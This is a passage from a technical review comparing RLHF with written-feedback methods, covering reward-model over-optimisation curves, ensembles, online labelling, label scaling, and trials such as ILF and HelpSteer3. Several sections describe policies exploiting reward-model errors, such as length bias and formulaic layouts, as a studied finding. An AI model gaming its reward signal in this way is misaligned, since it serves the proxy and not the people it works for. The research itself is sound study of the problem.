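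The $1/e$ result also does not directly apply to standard RLHF. A reward model trained on comparisons gives graded scores, so a bad response and a terrible one lead to different updates even if neither would count as a success. Christiano's policy for the driving game Enduro benefited from this because raters gave it credit for progress that the game's score did not count. Comparisons have the same problem as a pass-or-fail reward only if raters cannot tell which of two failures is closer to succeeding. In that case, a comment that located the error would be valuable. But a rater who can find the first wrong step in each of two proofs can usually also see which proof goes wrong later, so there may be few tasks on which people can write useful comments but cannot make useful comparisons.

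## Experiments with simulated raters: over-optimisation and the number of labels

Theory does not settle how many comparisons a real language model needs, or how long it can train on a reward model's scores before its answers get worse. Using human raters to answer either question would be very expensive, because each measurement needs new judgements of a new policy's answers. Researchers have therefore mostly used simulated raters, which are models that choose between answers in place of people.

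### A reward model in the rater's place

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the design that most later experiments copy. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained on real human comparisons, treated its scores as the truth, and called it the gold reward model. The experiment has four steps.

1. The starting policy writes two responses to each prompt, and the gold model scores both. The response with the higher score counts as the rater's choice.
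2. A smaller reward model, called the proxy, trains on these choices. It never receives the gold scores.
3. The policy trains on the proxy's scores with PPO, or best-of-N uses them to select responses.
4. The researchers score the resulting responses with the gold model, as often as they like, to find out whether the responses really improved.

The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Because they were smaller than the gold model, they couldn't reproduce it fully, just as no reward model captures everything that matters to a person.

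Labels from a model are also cheap. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) prompted commercial language models to choose between responses for $6 per thousand choices, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers cost. They checked whether the results carried over to people by training and judging the same methods on 10,000 human comparisons. The simulated and human rankings of the methods were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 counting only the models the team had trained itself.

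This success depended on imitating people's inconsistency. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human raters 65 per cent of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another (66 per cent). But its choices varied too little, and experiments with it gave qualitatively different results on over-optimisation from experiments with human raters. Dubois and colleagues replaced it with 13 simulated raters, built from different models and prompts, and reversed a quarter of the choices at random.

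Even a noisy simulated rater doesn't get tired or need longer to judge a long answer, so these experiments count labels but cannot measure the work of producing them. They also treat the rater's errors as correct. If the gold model has learned its human raters' preference for long answers, padding answers counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design misses any gap between the labels and what people want. The experiments therefore measure how well a method recovers one rater's preferences, without testing whether those preferences are good.

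### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

They described the gold score as a function of how far the policy had moved from the starting model. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

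$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have different values for best-of-N and reinforcement learning. In both formulas, $\alpha$ represents the benefit of optimising and $\beta$ the rate at which errors in the proxy reduce it. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$ with a value of 1.25, and the gain is back to zero at $d = 5$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls more gently. Its formula cannot be right very close to the starting model, where the slope is infinite.

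Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of $N$ up to 1,000. The formula then correctly predicted the gold scores up to $N = 60{,}000$.

The KL divergence of best-of-N needs no measurement, because it follows from $N$. Suppose that no two responses have the same score, and let $u$ be the share of the starting model's output that a response beats. For a single random response, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of $N$, the density at $u$ is $N u^{N-1}$, so best-of-N multiplies a response's original probability by that factor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor. Under the new density, $\log u$ averages $-1/N$, which gives

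$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits).

| $N$ | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

When responses can repeat, the formula gives an upper bound on the KL divergence (*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, 2024). In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the true KL divergence of best-of-4 is 0.56, and the formula gives 0.64.

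Reinforcement learning moves much further from the initial policy in KL divergence than best-of-N does for the same improvement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), a later study with the same design, ran best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, or about 8.4 nats, while some of its PPO runs passed 150 nats. Comparing best-of-N and PPO at equal KL divergence therefore does not compare them at equal levels of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found the two methods more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, and on that plot reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

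The gold score falls only if the proxy is wrong about responses unlike those it was trained on. Length bias can cause this, because the proxy keeps giving longer answers higher scores after the extra text has stopped helping. Random error alone can't make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any increase in the proxy's score is then real and half is noise, so optimisation improves quality by less than the score suggests but doesn't reduce it.

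Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and related methods, with win rates that fit the reinforcement learning formula fairly well.

### Reward model size, labels and the KL penalty

With 90,000 labels, larger proxies gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold $\alpha$ constant across proxy sizes, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

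More labels also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below it, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons produced a much better proxy, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. Larger proxies learned faster above the threshold but needed almost as many comparisons to reach it, although Gao and colleagues mention that other results at OpenAI contradicted this. If the threshold holds more widely, a trial that gives RLHF a few hundred comparisons tests it in a range where it hardly works.

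The KL penalty did less than its usual justification suggests, because adding it had the same effect as stopping the training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this could change with other training settings. Still, the result shows that a trial can easily underrate RLHF if it runs PPO for a fixed number of steps and evaluates only the final policy, since the gold score may have peaked much earlier.

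### Several reward models instead of one

One way to limit over-optimisation is to train several proxies and distrust a high score that only one of them gives. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. Suppose the five proxies score one response 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all score another response 1.2.

| Rule | First response | Second response |
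|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Lowest score | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1.08 | 1.20 |

Averaging favours the first response because a single proxy gives it a very high score. The other two rules favour the second, and work like the pessimistic estimates of Zhu and colleagues.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, both with perfect labels and with a quarter of the labels reversed. For best-of-N, the two cautious rules removed over-optimisation entirely. An ensemble raised the final gold score by about 30 per cent with perfect labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. PPO still over-optimised slightly, but adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped this without reducing quality. A single proxy needed a penalty twenty times as large, which made the policy noticeably worse.

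Results with human comparisons are less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. Yet two reward models with different pretraining picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for helpful replies. Test-set accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how a reward model will behave once a policy optimises against it.

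Ensembles still beat single reward models in these experiments, especially when the members had different pretraining. But the policy exploited errors that all the members shared, so assistants overused formulaic layouts and summaries became too long. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why this happens. Adding members averages away their independent errors, but the result converges on any bias they share. The argument doesn't depend on the reward models having learned from comparisons, so judges trained on written feedback face the same risk.

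### Fresh responses and fresh labels

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that if the policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. Going from one stage to two adds $0.69\,\beta d$, and going from three to four adds only $0.29\,\beta d$.

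Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, labelling new pairs for 1,000 instructions each time. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large divergences, although a little over-optimisation remained. The gains shrank after the third round, as would be expected from the formula.

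The best version trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. By the fourth round it had four times as many labels as in the first, so its advantage did not come purely from having newer labels. But a reward model trained only on the newest comparisons, with no more labels than in the first round, also prevented the collapse. Wolf and colleagues got better results by restarting the policy from the supervised model in each round than by continuing from the previous policy, because a policy that had over-optimised badly seldom recovered. This counts against the assumption behind Gao's prediction that each stage continues from the last.

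Some of the benefit of working online requires no new labels. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of using the same fixed set of comparisons. The first trained the policy directly on the stored pairs, as DPO does. The second fitted a preference model to those pairs, then used it to choose between new responses from the current policy. Tang and colleagues call the second method online, but both are offline RLHF by the definition used here, because the raters judged only old responses.

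Tang and colleagues compared training on fresh responses with training on stored pairs, using the same loss function for both and a gold preference model to score the results. On four datasets, training on fresh responses gave better answers at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak quality. The gap was widest on Stiennon's summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data. Poor tuning does not explain the gap, because they tried many settings for the stored pairs and only one for the fresh responses. The variety and quality of the stored responses did not convincingly explain it either. Policies trained on stored pairs became better at telling good answers from bad ones, but worse at writing good ones.

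A DPO baseline trained on an old public dataset therefore has two disadvantages. The raters never judged the new policy's responses, and the training never used those responses.

### How much more labels improve the policy

If extra labels bring little, saving them is easy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive the rate of return from a simple model. Suppose the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ random responses then exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different responses, and only a share $p$ of them is relevant to any given prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

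$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence. The first term in the braces reproduces the early part of Gao's curves, in which quality grows with the square root of the KL divergence. The second sets a ceiling that depends on the number of labels. To get the most out of the labels without over-optimising, $K$ should grow in proportion to the logarithm of their number.

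They tested the effect of the number of labels with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached. The square root of $\log M$ fitted these scores very well, although plain $\log M$ was about as good for the smallest proxy. The fit also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. One smooth curve fitted the whole range, so the threshold of 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues saw in 2022 may not apply to newer reward models.

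On this curve, going from 20,000 labels to 200,000 adds slightly less quality than going from 2,000 to 20,000. If the gain is exactly proportional to the square root of $\log M$, as in the theory, the increase to 200,000 labels raises the gain by only about 11 per cent.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) also found limited returns, but from a different kind of data. The researchers trained policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters, mainly for mathematics, science and programming. During training on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward model's scores rose steadily, while results on separate tests improved quickly and then levelled off. Sampling four responses to each prompt instead of one helped noticeably, but sampling sixteen added little more. Larger policies also gained less from the same reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on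 reasoning tests fell from 4.4 per cent for the smallest policy to 1.9 per cent for the largest.

In that experiment, Hou and colleagues increased the number of prompts for training the policy and kept the reward model fixed. They did not test the effect of more preference data, although later work has cited the study as evidence that such data brings insignificant gains. When they gave the reward model more data instead, best-of-N selection kept improving, most of all when the data covered more questions rather than more answers to the same ones. They tested this only on mathematics, with labels for whether a solution was correct. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also increased the number of prompts and found that performance fell when more newly collected ones were added, perhaps because good prompts are scarce.

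In Hou's experiments, best-of-N also improved much more than PPO as the number of samples grew. The reward model could identify better answers than the policy learned to write through PPO. More labels cannot close that gap, but a better training procedure might.

### A tenfold gain without written comments

The largest reported saving in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The team, at Google DeepMind, trained the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, an open language model. They used 200,000 different prompts on subjects from writing to science, with one comparison for each. The simulated rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and picked at random according to that probability,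 so it sometimes chose the response with the lower score. The team compared four algorithms.

| Algorithm | Responses that the rater compares | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Random pairs from the starting model | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Random pairs from the latest policy | Training from scratch after every 25,600 labels |
| Online RLHF | Random pairs from the current policy | Small adjustments after every 64 labels |
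| Information-directed exploration | The most informative pairs from the current policy | Small adjustments after every 64 labels |

With frequent updates, online training improved the policy for a while and then suddenly made it much worse. For each response in a pair, the update depends on $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the response would beat the other. If $p = 0.7$ for the better response, it gets a signal of $+0.2$ and the worse one gets $-0.2$. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. A nudge of 0.05 would change these signals to $+0.25$ and $-0.15$, so on balance the policy's own responses become slightly more likely. The nudge prevented the collapse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also prevented it, but gave worse results.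 The team developed its algorithms by trial and error and offers no theory of why the nudge works.

The fourth algorithm also estimates the part of the reward model's uncertainty that more labels could reduce. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model. These share the reward model's main network and together increase its size by less than 5 per cent. Each starts from different random values and predicts which response the rater will prefer. For every prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. The rater receives the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most.

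The variance across the networks' predictions distinguishes uncertainty that a label could reduce from a genuine toss-up. Suppose all 100 networks predict a 0.5 chance that the first response wins in one pair, while for another pair half of them predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases. A label on the first pair provides no information about which networks are right, because they all made the same prediction, while a label on the second provides about 0.53 bits about which half is right. In one of the team's examples, the prompt asks whether a remark about water in food is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

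With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method, which uses information-directed exploration, matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000, a measured gain of more than tenfold. Online RLHF with random pairs also did much better than offline RLHF, but the team gives no separate multiple for it. At 20,000 labels, periodic RLHF has not yet retrained, so it is still the same as offline RLHF, whereas the online methods have made more than 300 rounds of updates.

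The paper's more famous figure, a thousandfold gain, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve of the form $1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$ to each method's win rate after $n$ labels, then extended both curves. They predict that their method with one million labels would match offline RLHF with one billion. No run had more than 200,000 labels, so the prediction depends on the offline curve holding at 5,000 times the largest number tested. It also implies that the exponent $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. Small errors in either exponent would greatly change the predicted gain.

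The tenfold gain is better supported, but it comes from favourable conditions. The same simulator provided the labels and judged the results, so learning its peculiarities counted as success. Unlike a pool of contractors, it also followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and had one consistent set of preferences. It answered immediately, whereas people would have to finish each batch of 64 comparisons before the next update, which is possible but much harder to organise than sending out one large batch.

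### Choosing what to label

It is uncertain how much of the tenfold gain came from choosing informative pairs, because the evidence on this is mixed. Asghari and colleagues cite earlier methods with two- to fivefold gains on narrower sets of prompts. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) focuses on choosing prompts. It proves that picking prompts at random can waste labels and leave the policy well short of the best one, and proposes an algorithm that picks them actively. In RLTHF, a method from 2025, a language model labels everything first and people correct only the labels most likely to be wrong.

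By contrast, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that actively selecting pairs had no significant advantage over choosing them at random. The study trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with an online form of DPO, using several reward models and versions of GPT-5 as raters. Active selection took about 20 times as long per cycle. Its one clear benefit was stability. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model lost much of its general ability in some runs on random pairs, but not in runs on selected pairs.

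The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the methods select different pairs. Oh and colleagues picked prompts on which the policy was uncertain, but then took the pairs with the largest gap between the two implied rewards, whose winner the policy can already predict. Asghari and colleagues took pairs on which the networks disagreed. They also used a separate reward model, and found that online training without one was not competitive.

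Disagreement within an ensemble isn't always a good guide to which data to label, either. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that selecting data by an ensemble's uncertainty was no better than selecting it at random. Eisenstein and colleagues note that Gleave and Irving suspected the ensemble's members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model. The 100 networks in Asghari's ensemble share one too. The safest reading is that collecting labels online reliably helps, while the extra benefit of choosing which pairs to label depends on the method.

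### A baseline for language feedback

Many methods that learn from written comments collect them on the current model's responses, so part of their advantage over offline RLHF may come from fresher feedback. Asghari and colleagues show that comparisons alone, when fresh and well chosen, can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of ten. To attribute an improvement to language, a trial needs a second baseline that collects comparisons on the same schedule, and from the same policy, as the comments.

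Large savings in labels are also less impressive than they sound when extra labels bring small returns. On the curve that Aouad and colleagues derived, a method whose gain at 20,000 labels is 11 per cent higher than RLHF's would match RLHF at 200,000 labels. Developers can report the same small difference in quality as a modest rise in win rate or as a tenfold saving in data.

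## Trials that set human-written feedback against comparisons

A fair trial of written comments against comparisons gives both methods the same resources. Matching the number of items is easy but not very informative, because writing a comment usually takes longer than making a choice. Rater time is a better measure, and money is better still when one kind of feedback needs specialists. Computation matters both during training and afterwards, since a method that writes 64 answers to every request may need little computation to train but a lot to use. Both methods should also start from the same model and collect feedback on equally recent responses.

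A fair comparison also needs a strong RLHF baseline. Trials that use best-of-N as the baseline leave out PPO, and several recent trials train no policy. Instead, they measure how often a reward model picks the right answer on a benchmark, although Razin and colleagues found that this accuracy poorly predicts how fast a policy learns. None of the trials with human-written feedback meets every condition, and in the one that comes closest, raters marked errors instead of describing them.

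### Fine-tuning on refined summaries

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues repeated their 2022 experiment on a larger scale and named the method Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). Each round of ILF has five steps.

1. FeedME, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, summarises a Reddit post.
2. A crowdworker writes a comment on the summary's most important shortcoming.
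3. FeedME reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes five refinements.
4. FeedME answers yes or no to a question such as whether the new text incorporates the comment. The researchers worded the question in five ways and kept the refinement with the highest average probability of "yes".
5. The original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, trains to write the selected refinement when it sees only the post.

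FeedME would have been the natural model to train, but OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for it.

Scheurer and colleagues derive these steps from a target policy that resembles the exact solution in RLHF. This policy writes each summary $y$ with a probability $p^*(y)$ proportional to $\exp(R(y)/\tau)$, where $R$ is the summary's quality and $\tau$ sets how much quality counts. They cannot sample from it directly, so they sample from the comment-and-refine process. Each refinement should then have a weight of $p^*(y)/q(y)$, its target probability divided by the probability that the process would produce it. Computing $q(y)$ would require summing over every possible first summary and comment, so they assume it is the same for all refinements. They also let $\tau$ shrink towards zero, which gives all the weight to the refinement with the highest $R$, and they use FeedME's yes-or-no answer as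 $R$. No rater checks the result, so a misguided comment can enter the training data.

The two kinds of feedback were closely matched because the same crowdworker gave both for each of 5,000 posts, comparing two FeedME summaries, commenting on a third, and writing an ideal summary. Other people then judged each method on 698 new posts by ranking its summaries against human-written ones. The human-written summaries were a demanding standard, since people preferred them to the Reddit users' own summaries 72 per cent of the time. Data collection and human evaluation together cost $40,000.

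| Method, with 5,000 training items | Beats the human-written summary |
|---|---|
| FeedME without further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FeedME's first summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| ILF | 31.3% |
| ILF with best-of-64 (separate evaluation) | 50.8% |

For the comparison arm, Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on the crowdworkers' choices and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from FeedME. They did not run PPO, reasoning that best-of-N sampling often competes with it. The reward model was OPT-13B, an open model from Meta. They trained it to answer whether a summary was excellent, with "yes" as the label for preferred summaries and "no" for rejected ones, because this gave more accurate reward models than the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

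This comparison arm beat ILF and every other fine-tuned model at every dataset size. It also took less of the raters' time. Raters spent about one minute on each comparison and three on each comment, so 5,000 comparisons took about 85 hours and 5,000 comments about 255. But the comparison arm also had two other advantages. It sampled from FeedME, while ILF had to start from plain GPT-3, and it generated 64 summaries for every one it returned, a shift of about 3.2 nats from FeedME. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the best-of-64 summaries would have removed both differences, but the researchers did not try it.

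Combining the methods gave the best result. When the reward model chose among 64 summaries from the ILF model, the chosen summary beat the human-written one 50.8 per cent of the time. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that a model learns different things from comments and comparisons. That is plausible, but the 50.8 per cent figure comes from a separate evaluation in which the judges ranked a different set of summaries, so it is hard to say how much ILF improved on best-of-64 alone.

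### How much the comments contributed to ILF

ILF leads FeedME by 8.8 percentage points, but fine-tuning GPT-3 on FeedME's unrefined summaries, without any comments, produced 4.8 of those points. The refinements account for the remaining 4.0. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so if the errors are independent, the 4.0-point difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points and could be due to chance.

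Some of those 4.0 points may not come from the comments either. Scheurer and colleagues also asked FeedME to improve its summaries without showing it any feedback. People preferred these refinements to the first summaries 59.4 per cent of the time, compared with 63.9 per cent for refinements that used the comment. Choosing the best of five refinements that used the comment raised the latter figure to 69.1 per cent. Most of the improvement before selection therefore came from asking for another attempt. The trial didn't include a model fine-tuned on refinements made without comments, which would have isolated the value of the comments.

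The comments did change the content of the refinements. Refinements written with a comment addressed its main point 49.6 per cent of the time, or 57.4 per cent with selection, compared with 30.8 per cent for those written without one. People who wrote a summary from scratch, without seeing the comment, covered the point 74 per cent of the time. Even a 175-billion-parameter model of that generation therefore failed to address about half the comments, though newer models would probably do better.

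In the selection step, FeedME's choice among the refinements beat a random choice 56 per cent of the time, while picking the longest refinement did so 65 per cent of the time. The judges preferred longer summaries here too, and a method that trains on refinements can pick up the same bias towards length as a reward model.

Surprisingly, ILF did slightly better than training on human-written summaries, although people rated those summaries higher than the refinements. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the refinements are easier to learn. GPT-3 gave them a higher probability than the human summaries before any finetuning. After finetuning on 1,000 refinements, it also predicted new refinements better than a model finetuned on human summaries predicted new human summaries. ILF's 2.4-point advantage is small relative to the errors. If it is real, it favours refinements over demonstrations,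 but it isn't evidence about comparisons.

The claim that ILF needs very little data rests on the 2022 experiment, in which 100 comments were enough to beat FeedME. But in 2023, with 100 comments from crowdworkers, ILF did worse than FeedME and no better than fine-tuning on FeedME's first summaries. The researchers had written the 2022 comments themselves, often spelling out what the ideal summary should contain, so they could select the refinement whose meaning was closest to the comment. On the crowdworkers' more varied comments, that method of selection did no better than chance. Comments may be far more useful when the people writing them know how the method works.

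### Critiques with no comparisons to beat

*Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (Jin, Mehri and colleagues, 2023) makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. The Amazon team had annotators critique 1,000 answers and rewrite each one to match the critique. They then fine-tuned Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model, to produce both the critique and the revision. The resulting model revised ChatGPT's answers to 80 test questions. GPT-4 preferred the revised answers 56.6 per cent of the time after one revision and 65.9 per cent after five, and human judges preferred them 58.2 per cent of the time after one.

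Jin and colleagues conclude that models learn more easily from critiques than from comparisons, but they did not train any models on comparisons. Their 1,000 items also took a lot of work to produce, because a person wrote a complete, high-quality answer for each one and a second annotator reviewed every record. Other researchers have found that writing an answer can take more than twice as long as judging one.

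Their most useful experiment varied the format of the training data. One model learned to write a draft, a critique and a revision. Another learned to write a draft and a revision without the critique, and a third learned to write only the revised answer. On 486 prompts, human judges preferred the first model's answers to the second's 54.0 per cent of the time, and to the third's 64.0 per cent of the time. The critique helped, but less than drafting and revising did. All three formats used the same human-written revisions, so the 54 per cent is a reasonable estimate of the critique's separate value, though it doesn't account for the cost of collecting critiques.

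### Marking errors inside an answer

A rater can show where an answer goes wrong without writing a sentence about it. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, using PPO in both arms.

The first experiment changed only where in the text the reward arrives. The task was to make GPT-2's continuations less toxic, and an automatic toxicity detector supplied the reward. In one arm, the policy received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. In the other, it received a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity before the sentence was added minus its toxicity afterwards. If three sentences bring the toxicity from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.6, and then leave it there, their rewards are $-0.1$, $-0.5$ and 0. These add up to $-0.6$, while the single reward would be 0.4.

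The total rewards in the two arms differ by the same constant for every text, so, leaving aside discounting, both arms reward the same behaviour. Yet the highest toxicity among four samples averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with the single reward, and 0.081 after training with a reward for each sentence. The policy with sentence rewards also learned in fewer steps. PPO's value model could in principle have divided the single reward among the sentences, but it evidently did so badly. No rater took part, and the only extra computation came from running the detector more often.

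In the second experiment, the model answered ambiguous factual questions using given passages, and humans gave feedback on its answers. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a fairly small language model, on 1,000 human-written answers. They then collected two kinds of feedback from the same group of workers on its responses to about 2,850 more questions.

- **Marked errors.** The worker read one answer and marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. The worker also rewrote the answer to fix these errors.
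- **Comparisons.** The worker read four answers and gave a preference for each of the six possible pairs, with ties allowed.

Each task took about six minutes per question and paid $1.65. This was the only one of the trials to match the two kinds of feedback on questions, time, pay and starting model.

Three reward models were trained on the marks. The first scored each clause $+1$ or $-1$ for relevance, the second scored each sentence the same way for factual accuracy, and the third scored the whole answer for completeness. PPO used a weighted sum of the three scores, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. In the other arm, PPO used a single reward model fitted to the comparisons. Using three reward models instead of one added only about 1 per cent to the training time.

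On 200 test questions, human judges found that the policy trained on marked errors made fewer errors of every kind than the policy trained on comparisons. Its answers were more complete in 19.5 per cent of cases and less complete in 9.5 per cent. Its lead in overall quality was smaller, with judges preferring its answers in 30.5 per cent of cases, the other policy's in 24.5 per cent, and neither in 45 per cent. If each question had one verdict, it won 61 to 49, and a gap that large would arise by chance at least a quarter of the time.

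The pattern makes sense because each policy learned from what its raters had judged. Training on marked errors improved the qualities that the marks covered, while training on comparisons produced a policy that was nearly as good overall. Counting the reduction in each type of error as a separate win over RLHF would be a mistake, because the workers who judged the errors used the same definitions as the training data.

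The comparison arm also trained PPO against a weak reward model, which predicted the workers' choices on new pairs only 57.2 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The completeness model, which also learned from pairs, reached 70.9 per cent. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the question workers were asked, because judging a whole answer is more ambiguous than judging one quality. The answers in many pairs were probably also about equally good, because all four came from the same small model.

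The developers could also adjust the weights of the three reward models, which has no equivalent in ordinary RLHF. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4 shortened the average answer from 99 tokens to 75 and made answers less factual. Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches from the passages and averaged 179 tokens per answer. This control helps developers who want a particular style, but poorly chosen weights would cancel the advantage.

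Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of spending more labour on demonstrations, which the early RLHF trials had not done. They trained another T5 model on human-written answers to all 3,853 training questions, which took about 960 hours to write at 15 minutes each. The policy trained on marked errors needed about 250 hours of demonstrations and 285 hours of marking, yet its answers were more factual and more complete, so on this task feedback was a better use of people's time than more demonstrations.

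These marks give the location and category of an error but no explanation, so they are not language feedback. They support the theoretical view that locating an error brings much of the benefit often credited to comments. It is still unknown whether a written explanation would have added more in the same six minutes.

### The HelpSteer3 comments

Most later work with human-written comments relies on one dataset, *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). A team at the chip company NVIDIA collected comments from more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries on 81,642 responses, two for each prompt. The prompts covered general requests, science, coding in 14 programming languages and conversation in 13 natural languages. People with relevant degrees or work experience handled the science and coding tasks.

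Annotators began each comment by saying that the response was not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, then gave reasons. Comments were supposed to be 50 to 250 words long. Annotators could look things up online but could not use language models. They saw both responses to a prompt before finalising their comments, so even a comment on a single response reflects some comparison.

Between three and five people commented on each response, and the team kept the three whose overall ratings agreed most. When four people found a response perfect and one found it only slightly helpful, the one was usually mistaken. The team also dropped prompts on which the remaining three disagreed widely, because usually someone had missed or misunderstood something important. Written comments are subject to rater error, as comparisons are, and the team reduced it in the same way, by paying several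 people to judge the same response.

The team used the comments to build a system of three models. One drafts an answer, one trained on the human comments criticises it, and one trained on human edits rewrites it. At first, the editing model returned about 30 per cent of answers unchanged. Copying scores well under the supervised loss because human edits keep most of the original text. To stop the copying, the team fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to pairs of good and bad edits and trained the editor against it with reinforcement learning, so the system depended on learning from comparisons as well as comments.

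The team trained another editor on the same edits without the comments to test whether the comments mattered. The table shows results for both editors, before reinforcement learning, when they revised answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval contains fairly easy requests, and Arena Hard contains difficult ones, many about programming. A language model scores the answers on both benchmarks.

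| | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Edited without comments | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Edited with comments | 64.4 | 86.4 |

The editor did better without comments on easy requests and better with them on hard ones, though all three Arena Hard scores have margins of error of about 1.5 points. An editor can often improve a simple answer without being told what is wrong, but is more likely to need help with a difficult one.

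The HelpSteer3 team also compared the system with best-of-N, using an existing reward model. Choosing the best of 16 drafts scored 88.5 on Arena Hard. The system scored 91.0 by writing 8 drafts, generating 64 comments on each, keeping the 16 with the most constructive criticism, editing the drafts accordingly and choosing the best edit. Both procedures use the same reward model for the final choice, so the comments appear to add something beyond what the reward model provides. The team estimates that both generate about the same amount of text, but this seems to leave out the comments, because 64 of them are much longer than a draft. The comparison also does not match human effort, because best-of-16 used none of the new data.

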